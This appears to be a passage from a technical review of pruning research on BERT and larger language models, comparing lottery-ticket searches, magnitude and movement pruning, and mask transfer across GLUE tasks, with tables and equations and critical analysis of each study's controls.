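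Models pretrained from different seeds also have similar heads in different places. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained GPT-like models from scratch, with 50 seeds for most designs and 5 for GPT-2 Small. They matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another model, using the cosine between attention maps. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The vectors passed between layers were more stable across seeds than the heads that add to them. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads of the deeper models more alike across seeds without hurting performance.

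This means that a map of the important heads in one BERT would probably not apply to a BERT pretrained from a different seed. It can't explain why Prasanna's masks differ, because all five runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so head 3 in layer 5, for example, began with the same weights each time.

Measurements of weight changes suggest that repeated fine-tuning runs alter a model in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared which weights changed across runs with different seeds, data or algorithms, and found much more overlap than expected by chance. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) took the 16 main output directions of the change to each weight matrix and measured how far two runs shared them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs with different seeds scored 0.32 in one small language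 model and 0.51 in another, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for random directions. In the second model, runs on different data scored only 0.12 to 0.13.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to change a model in partly reproducible ways that depend on the data, at least in these newer models. A mask of surviving heads could easily fail to show this, since it records which heads the model can do without, not how training changed them.

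## Sparse subnetworks that match full BERT from its pretrained weights

When Prasanna and colleagues removed the smaller half of the weights in BERT's heads and MLP blocks, the rest could nearly match the full model after retraining. In concurrent work, Chen and colleagues looked for subnetworks that fully match it, and by their criterion they found one for every task they tried, with 40 to 90 percent of the weights removed. Changing either which weights were kept or their starting values made the results much worse on nearly every task. The values that pretraining gave the surviving weights therefore matter a great deal, but we learn much less from the experiment about what those weights do.

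The tasks were the nine in GLUE, masked-word prediction (BERT's main pretraining task), and SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. The SQuAD metric is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

The search for a subnetwork begins with the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and a mask $m$ that keeps everything. It then repeats four steps:

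1. Fine-tune the network on the task for the full schedule, which is three passes over the data for GLUE tasks.
2. Rank all the remaining weights in the network by absolute value and fix the smallest 10 percent at zero.
3. Reset every surviving weight to its pretrained value.
4. Stop if the network has reached the target sparsity. Otherwise, return to step 1.

After $k$ rounds, a fraction $0.9^k$ of the weights remains. Reaching 70 percent sparsity therefore takes about 12 rounds, and reaching 90 percent takes about 22. Each round is a complete fine-tuning run.

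Step 3 discards the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, so the final subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$ carries information about the task only in its mask. Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from −0.03 to −0.06 and another from 0.04 to 0.01. The first is more likely to survive pruning, even though it had the smaller magnitude before fine-tuning. If it survives, it starts the next round at −0.03 again.

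### What counts as a winning ticket

Let $S_T(\theta)$ be the score on task $T$ after fine-tuning from starting weights $\theta$ for a fixed number of steps. A subnetwork is *matching* if

$$S_T(m \odot \theta) \ge S_T(\theta_0)$$

A subnetwork is a *winning ticket* if it is matching and starts from the pretrained weights, $\theta = \theta_0$. It is *universal* for a set of tasks if it is matching on each of them, with a new classifier for each task. Frankle and Carbin also required a winning ticket to train at least as fast as the full network. Here, the fixed number of training steps replaces that condition.

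In practice, Chen and colleagues accepted a subnetwork as a winning ticket if the full model's average score was within one standard deviation of the subnetwork's. A reviewer of the paper thought this margin suited language tasks, where scores vary between runs, but objected to defining a term one way and then using it for something weaker. The margin is also wider on noisier tasks. On RTE, the ticket's standard deviation was 2.4 points, so a subnetwork two points worse than full BERT could still have counted as a winning ticket.

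The appendix applies the strict definition, which requires the subnetwork's average to equal or exceed the full model's. The highest sparsity that meets this standard stays at 70 percent on MNLI but falls from 90 to 70 percent on QQP, from 50 to 40 on CoLA and from 40 to 20 on SQuAD. It stays at 90 percent on WNLI, but full BERT scored only 54.9 percent there, below the 56 percent it would get by always giving the same answer. Excluding WNLI, the highest sparsities range from 20 to 70 percent.

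The full model was also slightly easier to match than it might have been. It averaged 82.4 percent on MNLI, while Hugging Face, whose code the researchers used, reports 83.95 percent.

### Changing the mask or the weights

Three controls test whether a ticket needs both its mask and its pretrained values. In the table, the CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | Winning ticket | Random mask | Random weights | Shuffled weights |
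|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| QNLI | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| MRPC | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| RTE | 60% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
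| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Masked words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 42.3 |

The random mask keeps a randomly chosen set of weights at their pretrained values, so it isolates the effect of which weights are kept. It lowers the MNLI score by 15 points. On CoLA, where half of the weights remain, the model loses most of its ability to judge grammar.

The random-weights control keeps the ticket's mask but replaces the pretrained values with random ones, to test whether the mask is enough by itself. It scores 61.0 on MNLI, the same as Kovaleva and colleagues got from a complete BERT with random weights, so the mask gives a random network no visible advantage.

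The third control, which shuffles the pretrained values within each layer, tests on BERT itself whether pretraining mainly brings the weights to a good scale. Shuffled weights recover 9 of the 22 points that separate random weights from the ticket on MNLI, but little on CoLA. They sometimes do better at lower sparsities. On QQP with 70 percent of the weights removed, they score 85.5, against 77.8 for random weights and 90.3 for the ticket. Scale therefore seems to account for a fair part of the benefit on some large tasks, though never for all of it.

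On SQuAD, shuffled weights scored 77.4 at 20 percent sparsity but only 24.2 at 40 percent, an oddly large drop. Chen and colleagues give no standard deviations for the controls, so a single failed run could explain it.

The controls show that the ticket depends on particular values in particular places. Because each control disrupts the whole network at once, the results can't identify which mechanisms those values implement, or whether the values help mainly by making training go smoothly. Answering those questions would require an experiment that destroys one mechanism and leaves the rest of the network trainable.

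### Why random masks fail for weights but not for heads

A random half of BERT's heads retrains almost as well as a carefully chosen half, yet a random half of its weights is nearly useless on CoLA. As with the bad subnetworks of single weights in Prasanna and colleagues' study, the likely cause is damage to the matrices that remain. If $W$ is a pretrained matrix and $m \odot W$ is what the mask leaves of it, the cosine similarity between the two is

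$$\cos(W, m \odot W) = \frac{\lVert m \odot W \rVert^2}{\lVert W \rVert \, \lVert m \odot W \rVert} = \frac{\lVert m \odot W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

A random mask with sparsity $s$ keeps a share $1-s$ of the sum of squares on average, so the cosine is about $\sqrt{1-s}$. Removing the smallest weights does much less damage. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the figures are:

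| Sparsity | Cosine after random removal | Cosine after removing the smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.66 |

These numbers are approximate because real weights are not exactly normally distributed, and pruning by rank across the whole network removes more weights from some matrices than from others. But they fit the SQuAD results, where random masks scored 85.7 at 20 percent sparsity and 31.8 at 40 percent.

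A random mask does this damage to every matrix in every layer, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Removing whole heads leaves the remaining matrices intact. That would explain why the small sets of heads and MLP blocks that Prasanna and colleagues tested all reached about 76 percent on MNLI, while a random 30 percent of individual weights reached only 67.5 percent.

The failure of random masks is weak evidence that a task depends on a few special weights. A random mask may fail because it breaks every copy of a mechanism, however many pretraining left. Both the reuse and starting-point explanations predict this.

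### Resetting to a later point

Earlier researchers had found winning tickets only in small networks. In larger ones, they had to reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, a technique called rewinding. BERT doesn't need this. Resetting to points between 5 and 50 percent of the way through fine-tuning raised the MNLI score from 82.5 to at most 83.1, and no other task gained more than 2 points. On RTE, the score fell from 66.1 to about 62. (Chen and colleagues also mention a drop on STS-B, but their table shows steady scores there.)

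Pretraining seems to take BERT past the point in training after which lottery tickets can be found. This could be because the pretrained weights already contain useful mechanisms, or because training from them is stable.

Subnetworks that kept their fine-tuned weights after pruning scored up to 2 points higher on some tasks than those reset to their pretrained weights, and up to 3 points lower on others. After a reset, a subnetwork could mostly relearn what its weights had gained from fine-tuning.

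### Transfer between tasks

If the tasks draw on the same general structure, a mask found on one should also work for the others. To test this, Chen and colleagues pruned BERT to 70 percent sparsity on each task, reset the weights and fine-tuned the subnetwork on every other task. Many of these subnetworks were too sparse to be winning tickets even on their own task, so the researchers compared each one with the subnetwork found on the target task.

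By this standard, only three of the eleven masks did as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. The MNLI mask transferred to four tasks, the SQuAD mask to three, the MRPC mask to one and the WNLI mask to none. When scores within 2.5 points also counted as a match, seven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks. Masks from tasks with more training examples tended to transfer better, but similarity between tasks made no visible difference.

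The mask found on masked-word prediction transferred to every task. On CoLA, it even beat the mask selected with CoLA's own labels:

| Target task | Full BERT | Mask from the target task | Mask from masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| CoLA | 54.5 | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 |

This subnetwork only loosely fits the definition of universal, since it scores almost 8 points below full BERT on CoLA. The researchers also tested the mask from masked-word prediction at the same sparsity as each task's own winning ticket. It equalled or came within about a point of full BERT on most tasks, but fell short by 1.7 points on QQP, 1.8 on MRPC and 2.9 on CoLA.

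The amount of data explains only a little of this advantage. When Chen and colleagues limited masked-word prediction to the same number of examples as the target task, the mask it produced still beat the target task's own mask on SST-2 (91.4 against 90.9) and CoLA (44.2 against 39.4), and nearly matched it on SQuAD.

These results favour the reuse explanation. Pruning used no CoLA labels to choose this mask, yet the weights it kept worked better for CoLA than those chosen with the labels. That makes sense if judging grammar relies on mechanisms that BERT also uses to predict words. If fine-tuning built separate mechanisms, it is less obvious why preserving word prediction should help so much. However, the mask may help simply because it damages the pretrained network least and so leaves the easiest starting point for fine-tuning.

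Masks found on a single task can transfer poorly to other tasks. The link with dataset size suggests that a few thousand examples don't give the pruning procedure enough information to choose a good mask. Another possible explanation is that each task uses a different part of the general structure, so pruning on one task removes parts that another uses. But then masks should transfer better between related tasks than between unrelated ones, and they don't.

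At 50 percent sparsity, performance also depends on the target task. Every mask, including the one from WNLI's 634 examples, equalled or exceeded full BERT on QQP and QNLI, and every mask except MNLI's own did so on MNLI. On CoLA, every mask fell short by 0.7 to 5.7 points, and on MRPC the largest loss was 6.6 points, with the mask from WNLI. With half of the weights left, the source of the mask hardly matters if the new task has plenty of labelled data. This is compatible with construction, because a model could most easily learn something new on those tasks.

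### How similar the masks are

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as their intersection divided by their union. They found that masks from different downstream tasks share more than 90 percent of the pruned weights, while the mask from masked-word prediction differed more from the others. Both results surprised the researchers because the downstream masks transferred badly and the masked-word prediction mask transferred well.

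This is somewhat less surprising when one looks at the weights that remain. Suppose two masks each remove 70 percent of the weights, and the overlap of the removed weights is 0.90. Both masks remove the same 66 percent or so of all weights, and each removes about another 4 percent that the other keeps. Because each mask keeps only 30 percent, that 4 percent is about an eighth of its remaining weights. This difference may be enough to matter for a task with little data.

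Pretraining seems to decide most of the mask. Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, skipped the repeated training and removed the smallest pretrained weights all at once, before any fine-tuning. They could remove 21.5 percent of BERT-base's weights without hurting performance on any of their downstream tasks. Up to the point where performance starts to fall sharply, which they call essential sparsity, their masks had a cosine similarity above 98 percent with lottery-ticket masks. Two random masks that each keep half of the weights would have a similarity of about 50 percent.

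Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the compute-intensive search gains little, but the transfer results of Chen and colleagues suggest an exception for tasks with little training data. Their one-shot mask, at 50 percent sparsity, matched full BERT on MNLI, QQP and QNLI but lost 8.8 points on MRPC and 7.2 on RTE.

Jaiswal and colleagues also tracked BERT's sparsity during pretraining. It rose sharply after a certain number of steps, and pretraining on more data raised it further. They interpret this as knowledge concentrating in fewer weights. Weight sizes alone can't confirm that interpretation, but the timing shows that much of the structure the masks rely on exists before fine-tuning.

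### Choosing a mask by how well it preserves pretraining

If the best mask is the one that preserves BERT's ability to predict words, it should help to optimise for that directly. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training*, did so with all the pretrained weights frozen. They gave each weight a real-valued score $\bar{M}_{ij}$ and kept the weight if its score reached a threshold $\phi$:

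$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar{M}_{ij} \ge \phi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \bar{M} \leftarrow \bar{M} - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M}$$

The threshold function is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient. The update rule therefore applies the gradient for the binary mask $M$ directly to the scores, with learning rate $\eta$. One version used the loss $\mathcal{L}$ from masked-word prediction, and another trained the mask so that the subnetwork produced vectors similar to full BERT's. Both started from the mask that removes the smallest weights in each matrix. The researchers then fine-tuned the chosen subnetworks on six GLUE tasks and SQuAD.

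Between 60 and 90 percent sparsity, the learned masks gave better average scores than iterative magnitude pruning on masked-word prediction, and they reached that method's best score with 8.4 times fewer training steps. But at 90 percent sparsity, all methods scored only about half as well as full BERT.

Subnetworks with a lower loss on masked words right after pruning generally scored better after fine-tuning. The weights were frozen during the search, so the lower loss came entirely from choosing which pretrained weights to keep. This is good evidence that the surviving pretrained structure helps the later tasks.

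Liu and colleagues point out exceptions to the correlation. At 50 percent sparsity, preserving word prediction better brought little or no gain on the tasks. Between 60 and 80 percent, one-shot magnitude masks were worse than random masks at predicting words but better after fine-tuning. A mask can therefore ruin the network's output but leave weights that help it recover during fine-tuning. This is easier to explain if the mask preserves a good starting point for training than if it preserves a working mechanism, although a damaged mechanism that training can repair might also survive.

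Of the masks compared, those from iterative pruning and those learned by predicting masked words were the least alike, yet both clearly outperformed the one-shot mask. Liu and colleagues suggest that winning tickets may lie in several separate regions of the space of masks. So even if tasks reuse pretrained structure, they don't depend on one particular set of weights.

### Light pruning of heads and MLP blocks

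Whole heads and MLP blocks can also form winning tickets if pruning is light enough. In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) argued that Prasanna and colleagues had missed this by pruning too far. Liang's group used the same kind of importance score to remove between 10 and 80 percent of the heads and MLP blocks in one step, then reset the rest to pretrained values and fine-tuned again. For each task, they kept the sparsity that did best on a tenth of the development set and called the resulting subnetworks super tickets.

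BERT-base's average score over eight GLUE tasks rose from 82.8 to 83.7 with an average of 86.8 percent of the weights left. It gained 3.3 points on RTE and 0.4 points in accuracy on QQP, but did not improve on MNLI. Liang and colleagues explain the gains by a trade-off between bias and variance. Removing unneeded parts makes the model less sensitive to chance features of a small training set, but removing too much leaves it unable to fit the task. In BERT-large, the super tickets' scores did vary less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.72 on RTE, compared with 1.17 for the full model.

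Some of the gain may come from selection, because the pruned model was the best of eight, while the full model was not chosen from several. The examples used for selection also came from the development set on which the two models were compared. The pruned model still had a higher average on the separate test set, 80.4 compared with 79.6, but the full model's test scores came from Devlin and colleagues, who trained it differently.

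The losing sets, those with the lowest importance scores, are more informative about reuse because they did much worse than the full model even under light pruning. When pruning removes 10 percent of the elements, the winning and losing sets share almost 90 percent of their elements, by the overlap formula for "good" and "bad" subnetworks. The damage must come from removing roughly 14 heads and one MLP block, and up to six passes of fine-tuning could not make up for that loss. Under heavy pruning, the winning set's advantage disappeared, in line with Prasanna and colleagues' results.

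Liang and colleagues also compared importance scores across eight tasks. Many heads and blocks were about equally important for more than five of them, while a few mattered mainly for CoLA, or for CoLA and STS-B together. Small subnetworks also differed most on these two tasks when Prasanna and colleagues retrained them. The agreement suggests that pretraining left some structure that most tasks share and some that only a few need. However, the scores come from fine-tuned models, so they could partly reflect changes made during fine-tuning.

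### Tickets in large language models

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats the lottery-ticket phenomenon as well supported but finds that it has not become a practical method, because nobody has a good way to identify the tickets in advance. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) describes two more difficulties with large language models. Researchers consider full retraining after pruning too expensive, and removing the smallest weights often fails. A few inputs to a layer can be extremely large in these models, so a small weight attached to one of them may be essential.

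Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent of the random-weights control in *Small LLMs*. They pretrained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half and retrained it on another 50 billion. They then trained the same pruned architectures from random weights, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight benchmarks.

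| Pruning method | What it removes | Random weights, 50 billion | Pruned model | Random weights, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | vector and MLP width | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | heads and MLP width | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | vector and MLP width | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| SparseGPT | single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
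| Wanda | single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

With equal retraining, networks with inherited weights scored 4 to 9 points higher than random networks. When the random networks were trained on as much data as the whole pruning process used, the advantage shrank to about a point for single-weight pruning and reversed for the two Minitron methods. Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning passes on knowledge that more data can't replace. Their table supports this less clearly than they suggest, since FLAP and Sheared LLaMA also stayed ahead in accuracy. For the Minitron methods, the benefit of inherited weights nearly disappeared when pruning removed about 81 percent of the model.

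This experiment retrained the models on general text, so it doesn't test fine-tuning directly. But it shows that a control with random weights can exaggerate how irreplaceable the pretrained weights are if the random network gets much less training. Chen and colleagues trained their random networks for only the usual few passes over the labelled data, while BERT had been pretrained on billions of words.

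Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, appear to contradict the BERT results on random masks. They trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and a sorting task whose answers a program can check. Updating a random 1 percent of the weights worked about as well as updating all of them. Of 20 random masks with almost no weights in common, nearly every one gave results that matched or exceeded full training. Performance collapsed only when fewer than about 0.01 percent of the weights could change.

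But their masks leave the other 99 percent of the weights in the network at their pretrained values, whereas a lottery-ticket mask sets the excluded weights to zero. The experiment shows that many different small sets of weights can adapt an intact pretrained model to a task, but it doesn't test whether any of them could do the task alone.

Adewuyi and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the result. Reinforcement learning of this kind keeps each update small, and they estimate that only about 44 directions in weight space had much effect on the 0.5-billion-parameter model's behaviour in the sorting task. If each direction involves many weights, a random sample of a few million weights can approximate a move in any of them. Full training also tends to settle on a small set of changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that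 many weights move early on, but most return to their initial values. Together, the two studies suggest that the weights that change during ordinary training are not the only ones that could have worked.

These models are easy to steer, which fits the reuse explanation because training so few weights leaves little room to build something new. However, 1 percent of the larger model is still about 15 million weights, and Adewuyi and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Training also collapsed more often in their experiments with random masks than with full training.

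## Pruning before fine-tuning and pruning by how weights move

Removing BERT's smallest pretrained weights gives nearly the same mask as a full lottery-ticket search on a task. This means either that pretraining determines which weights a task needs or that a weight's size is a poor guide to what fine-tuning does with it. *Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) pruned BERT before fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning first did not improve the choice of weights. But *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) selected weights by how fine-tuning changed them and did much better than magnitude pruning when very few weights were left.

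### Three levels of pruning

Gordon and colleagues started from pretrained BERT-base and removed the smallest weights in each matrix, including the token embeddings, over the course of 10,000 steps of further pretraining. They continued pretraining for another 90,000 steps so that the remaining weights could adjust. Then they fine-tuned each pruned model on the five GLUE tasks with more than 6,000 training examples (MNLI, QQP, QNLI, SST-2 and CoLA).

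The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the five tasks. Always giving the most common answer would score about 54. The pretraining loss applies to the two columns after it.

| Weights removed | Pretraining loss | Pruned before fine-tuning | Set to zero, then free to change | Pruned after fine-tuning | Random weights pruned before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
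| 30% | 1.86 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| 40% | 1.93 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 78.8 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| 70% | 2.62 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 71.6 |
| 80% | 3.44 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 69.3 |
| 90% | 5.83 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |

Gordon and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. Removing 30 to 40 percent of the weights does not harm pretraining or the later tasks, though the pretraining loss is slightly higher at 40 percent. Beyond that, the model loses pretraining information that the tasks could have used. From about 70 percent, it also has too few adjustable weights to fit the larger training sets.

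Random pruning was far more harmful than magnitude pruning. With half of the weights removed, the pretraining loss was 4.73 for random pruning and 2.03 for magnitude pruning. Both models had the same number of weights and the same 90,000 steps to recover, so the number of weights can't explain the difference.

### Lost information and lost capacity

Pruning a weight erases its pretrained value and stops fine-tuning from giving it a new one. To separate these effects, Gordon and colleagues set the same weights to zero as in pruning but let them change during fine-tuning. They call this information deletion, because the model loses the pretrained values but keeps its full capacity to learn.

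Freeing the weights made almost no difference up to 60 percent sparsity. Lost information therefore accounts for nearly all of the damage in the middle regime. At 90 percent, freeing the weights raised the average by 4.5 points, so lost capacity also matters there. MNLI and QQP, the tasks with the most data, gained the most (8.1 and 6.4 points), while SST-2 gained 2.7 points and CoLA gained none.

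The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models with freed weights trained for 13 to 15 passes over the data and the pruned ones for only 3. Extra training did not improve the intact model, but it might have helped a heavily pruned one, so some of the apparent loss of capacity could be due to too little training.

The MNLI result at 90 percent pruning is more informative about the three explanations of fine-tuning. With all its weights free to change, the model fitted the training examples almost perfectly (a loss of 0.01, against 0.20 for the intact model), yet it scored only 72.9 percent on new examples, about 10 points below intact BERT. So 392,000 labelled examples were not enough to replace what pretraining had stored. This counts against a strong form of the construction explanation. It also rules out the idea that pretrained weights help only by making the training error easier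 to reduce, although a starting point can also influence which of many good fits training reaches.

The same experiment is uninformative on CoLA. The model ended at 69.1 percent accuracy with a training loss of 0.61 whether or not the weights could change. Training seems to have failed, with the model giving every sentence the same label.

Losing information also reduced accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Between 50 and 80 percent deletion, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on CoLA and by 1.0 on QQP. On each task, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the pretraining loss rose, but the slopes differed. Gordon and colleagues could not tell whether what BERT learned in pretraining is less useful for QQP or whether QQP has enough training examples to compensate for losing it.

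### Pruning after fine-tuning

Gordon and colleagues found that pruning BERT after fine-tuning worked no better than pruning it beforehand. One would expect fine-tuning first to make pruning easier, because a task should need only part of the information in BERT. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, pruned it, and trained it for another five to seven. From 70 percent sparsity, the resulting models scored 1 to 2 points lower than those pruned beforehand. This comparison is also confounded, because the models pruned beforehand could adapt during 100,000 steps of training on general text, while the others had only the task's examples.

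The masks give more direct evidence, since fine-tuning before pruning changed less than 6 percent of the choices about which weights to remove. Fine-tuning shifted a weight's position in the ranking by size by 0 to 4 percent on average, with the largest shifts on large datasets and at high learning rates. Longer fine-tuning didn't help, because the ranking settled again after about one pass through the data.

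The stability follows almost automatically from magnitude pruning, so it is weak evidence that pretraining has already identified the weights each task needs. BERT's weights are roughly normally distributed in each matrix, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. To remove half of them, magnitude pruning deletes every weight with a magnitude below about 0.027. Near that threshold, a weight has to change by only 0.0025 to move 4 percent of the way through the ranking. If a task relies heavily on a weight of 0.002 and fine-tuning triples it to 0.006, the weight is still far below the threshold, and pruning removes it.

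A magnitude mask therefore keeps the weight ranking from pretraining when fine-tuning takes small steps. Small steps are consistent with all three explanations, so the stability of these masks is weak evidence of reuse.

### Scoring weights by movement

Movement pruning selects weights using the fine-tuning process itself. Each weight $W_{ij}$ has a score $S_{ij}$, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 for the weights with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. A layer with input $x$ computes

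$$a_i = \sum_j W_{ij} M_{ij} x_j$$

Sanh and colleagues apply the gradient for the mask directly to the scores, as Liu and colleagues did with frozen weights. (This approximation is called the straight-through estimator.) The gradients for the score and the weight are then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} W_{ij} x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} M_{ij} x_j$$

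For a weight that is still in the network, $M_{ij} = 1$, so the first gradient is just the second multiplied by $W_{ij}$. Gradient descent on the scores with learning rate $\alpha_S$ adds up these products over training:

$$S_{ij}^{(T)} = -\alpha_S \sum_{t<T} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^{(t)} W_{ij}^{(t)}$$

If the weights also follow plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\alpha_W$, each step changes a weight by $\Delta W = -\alpha_W \, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W$. Every term in the sum is then proportional to $W \Delta W$. This is positive when a positive weight increases or a negative weight decreases, which means that the weight is moving away from zero. For small steps, the terms add up to

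$$S^{(T)} \approx \frac{\alpha_S}{2\alpha_W}\left(W_T^2 - W_0^2\right)$$

where $W_0$ and $W_T$ are the weight's values before and after training. Three weights show how this differs from magnitude, taking the two learning rates as equal:

| Weight | Before | After | Magnitude | Movement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.045 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.003 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | +0.010 |

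If only one of A and B can stay, magnitude pruning keeps A and movement pruning keeps B. C outranks B under both methods. It moved only a third as far as B, but movement pruning still favours large weights among those that grow.

The score resembles the importance score that Michel and colleagues gave to attention heads, but it keeps the sign, so harmful weights score low, and it accumulates over training. Masked weights also keep getting updated scores, so a weight can return if it turns out to be useful for the task.

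### Movement against magnitude

Sanh and colleagues pruned BERT-base gradually while fine-tuning it for 6 to 10 passes over the training data, with the embeddings frozen. They also tried a "soft" version, which keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and uses a penalty to push scores down. In the table, SQuAD scores are F1 and the others are accuracy in percent. The shares of weights left exclude the embeddings.

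| Task | Full BERT | Weights left | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 10% | 77.8 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 3% | 68.9 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 10% | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 3% | 72.1 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |

With 3 percent of the weights left, about 2.6 million, soft movement pruning beat magnitude pruning by 10 points on MNLI and 25 on SQuAD. Magnitude pruning was better when more than 70 percent of the weights were left. At that level, movement pruning may do unnecessary damage by discarding large weights because they shrank a little.

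When the weights of all layers were ranked together, movement pruning kept many in the lowest layers and removed most in the highest, while magnitude pruning cut all layers about equally. Li and colleagues likewise found that pruning during fine-tuning removed the top layers' heads first.

Much of movement pruning's advantage comes from how Sanh and colleagues trained the magnitude baseline. Kurtic and Alistarh (*GMP*, 2022) retuned magnitude pruning with a large first cut, more time to recover between later cuts, and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. They also changed distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the full one, by making the full model's predictions less certain so that they conveyed more about the alternatives. The following results all use distillation and ten passes over the data.

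| Task | Weights left | Magnitude, original tuning | Soft movement | Magnitude, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 10% | 78.3 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| MNLI | 3% | 69.4 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| QQP | 10% | 79.8 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| QQP | 3% | 72.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| SQuAD | 10% | 80.1 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| SQuAD | 3% | 59.6 | 82.3 | 81.3 |

Retuned magnitude pruning did better in four of the six comparisons. Kurtic and Alistarh warn against concluding that magnitude is the better criterion, since movement pruning might also improve with the same tuning. A later paper, *How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023), again attributes magnitude pruning's poor reputation on BERT to badly designed schedules.

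They also repeated the comparison between pruning before and after fine-tuning under better conditions. With 90 percent of the weights removed, pruning during pretraining gave 83.2 percent on MNLI and pruning during 30 passes of fine-tuning gave 82.7. With 97 percent removed, the scores were 80.3 and 80.9, respectively. A mask chosen without using the task is therefore about as good as one chosen for it, as Gordon and colleagues had found.

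But their 90 percent sparse model had scored only 64.8 on MNLI, more than 18 points lower. Kurtic and Alistarh left the embeddings intact and used a full model as a teacher, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tenth of the weights in BERT's layers are evidently enough for a good MNLI classifier. The sparsity at which the model runs out of capacity depends heavily on how one prunes and trains it.

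### What movement reveals about fine-tuning

Movement masks work well even though they ignore much of the ranking of weights from pretraining, so the gradients from a labelled task must carry their own information about which weights matter. The retuning results make it less clear that this information is better than what the magnitudes provide.

Weight movement doesn't prove that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. When weight B grows from 0.02 to 0.08, it could be strengthening a weak connection in a mechanism that pretraining built or forming part of a new one, and its score would be the same either way. Sanh and colleagues also let the surviving weights keep their fine-tuned values, whereas Chen and colleagues reset theirs to the pretrained ones. A movement-pruned model's accuracy therefore depends on both which weights were kept and the values they learned. Resetting the surviving weights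 to their pretrained values and fine-tuning again would show how much the choice of weights contributes by itself.

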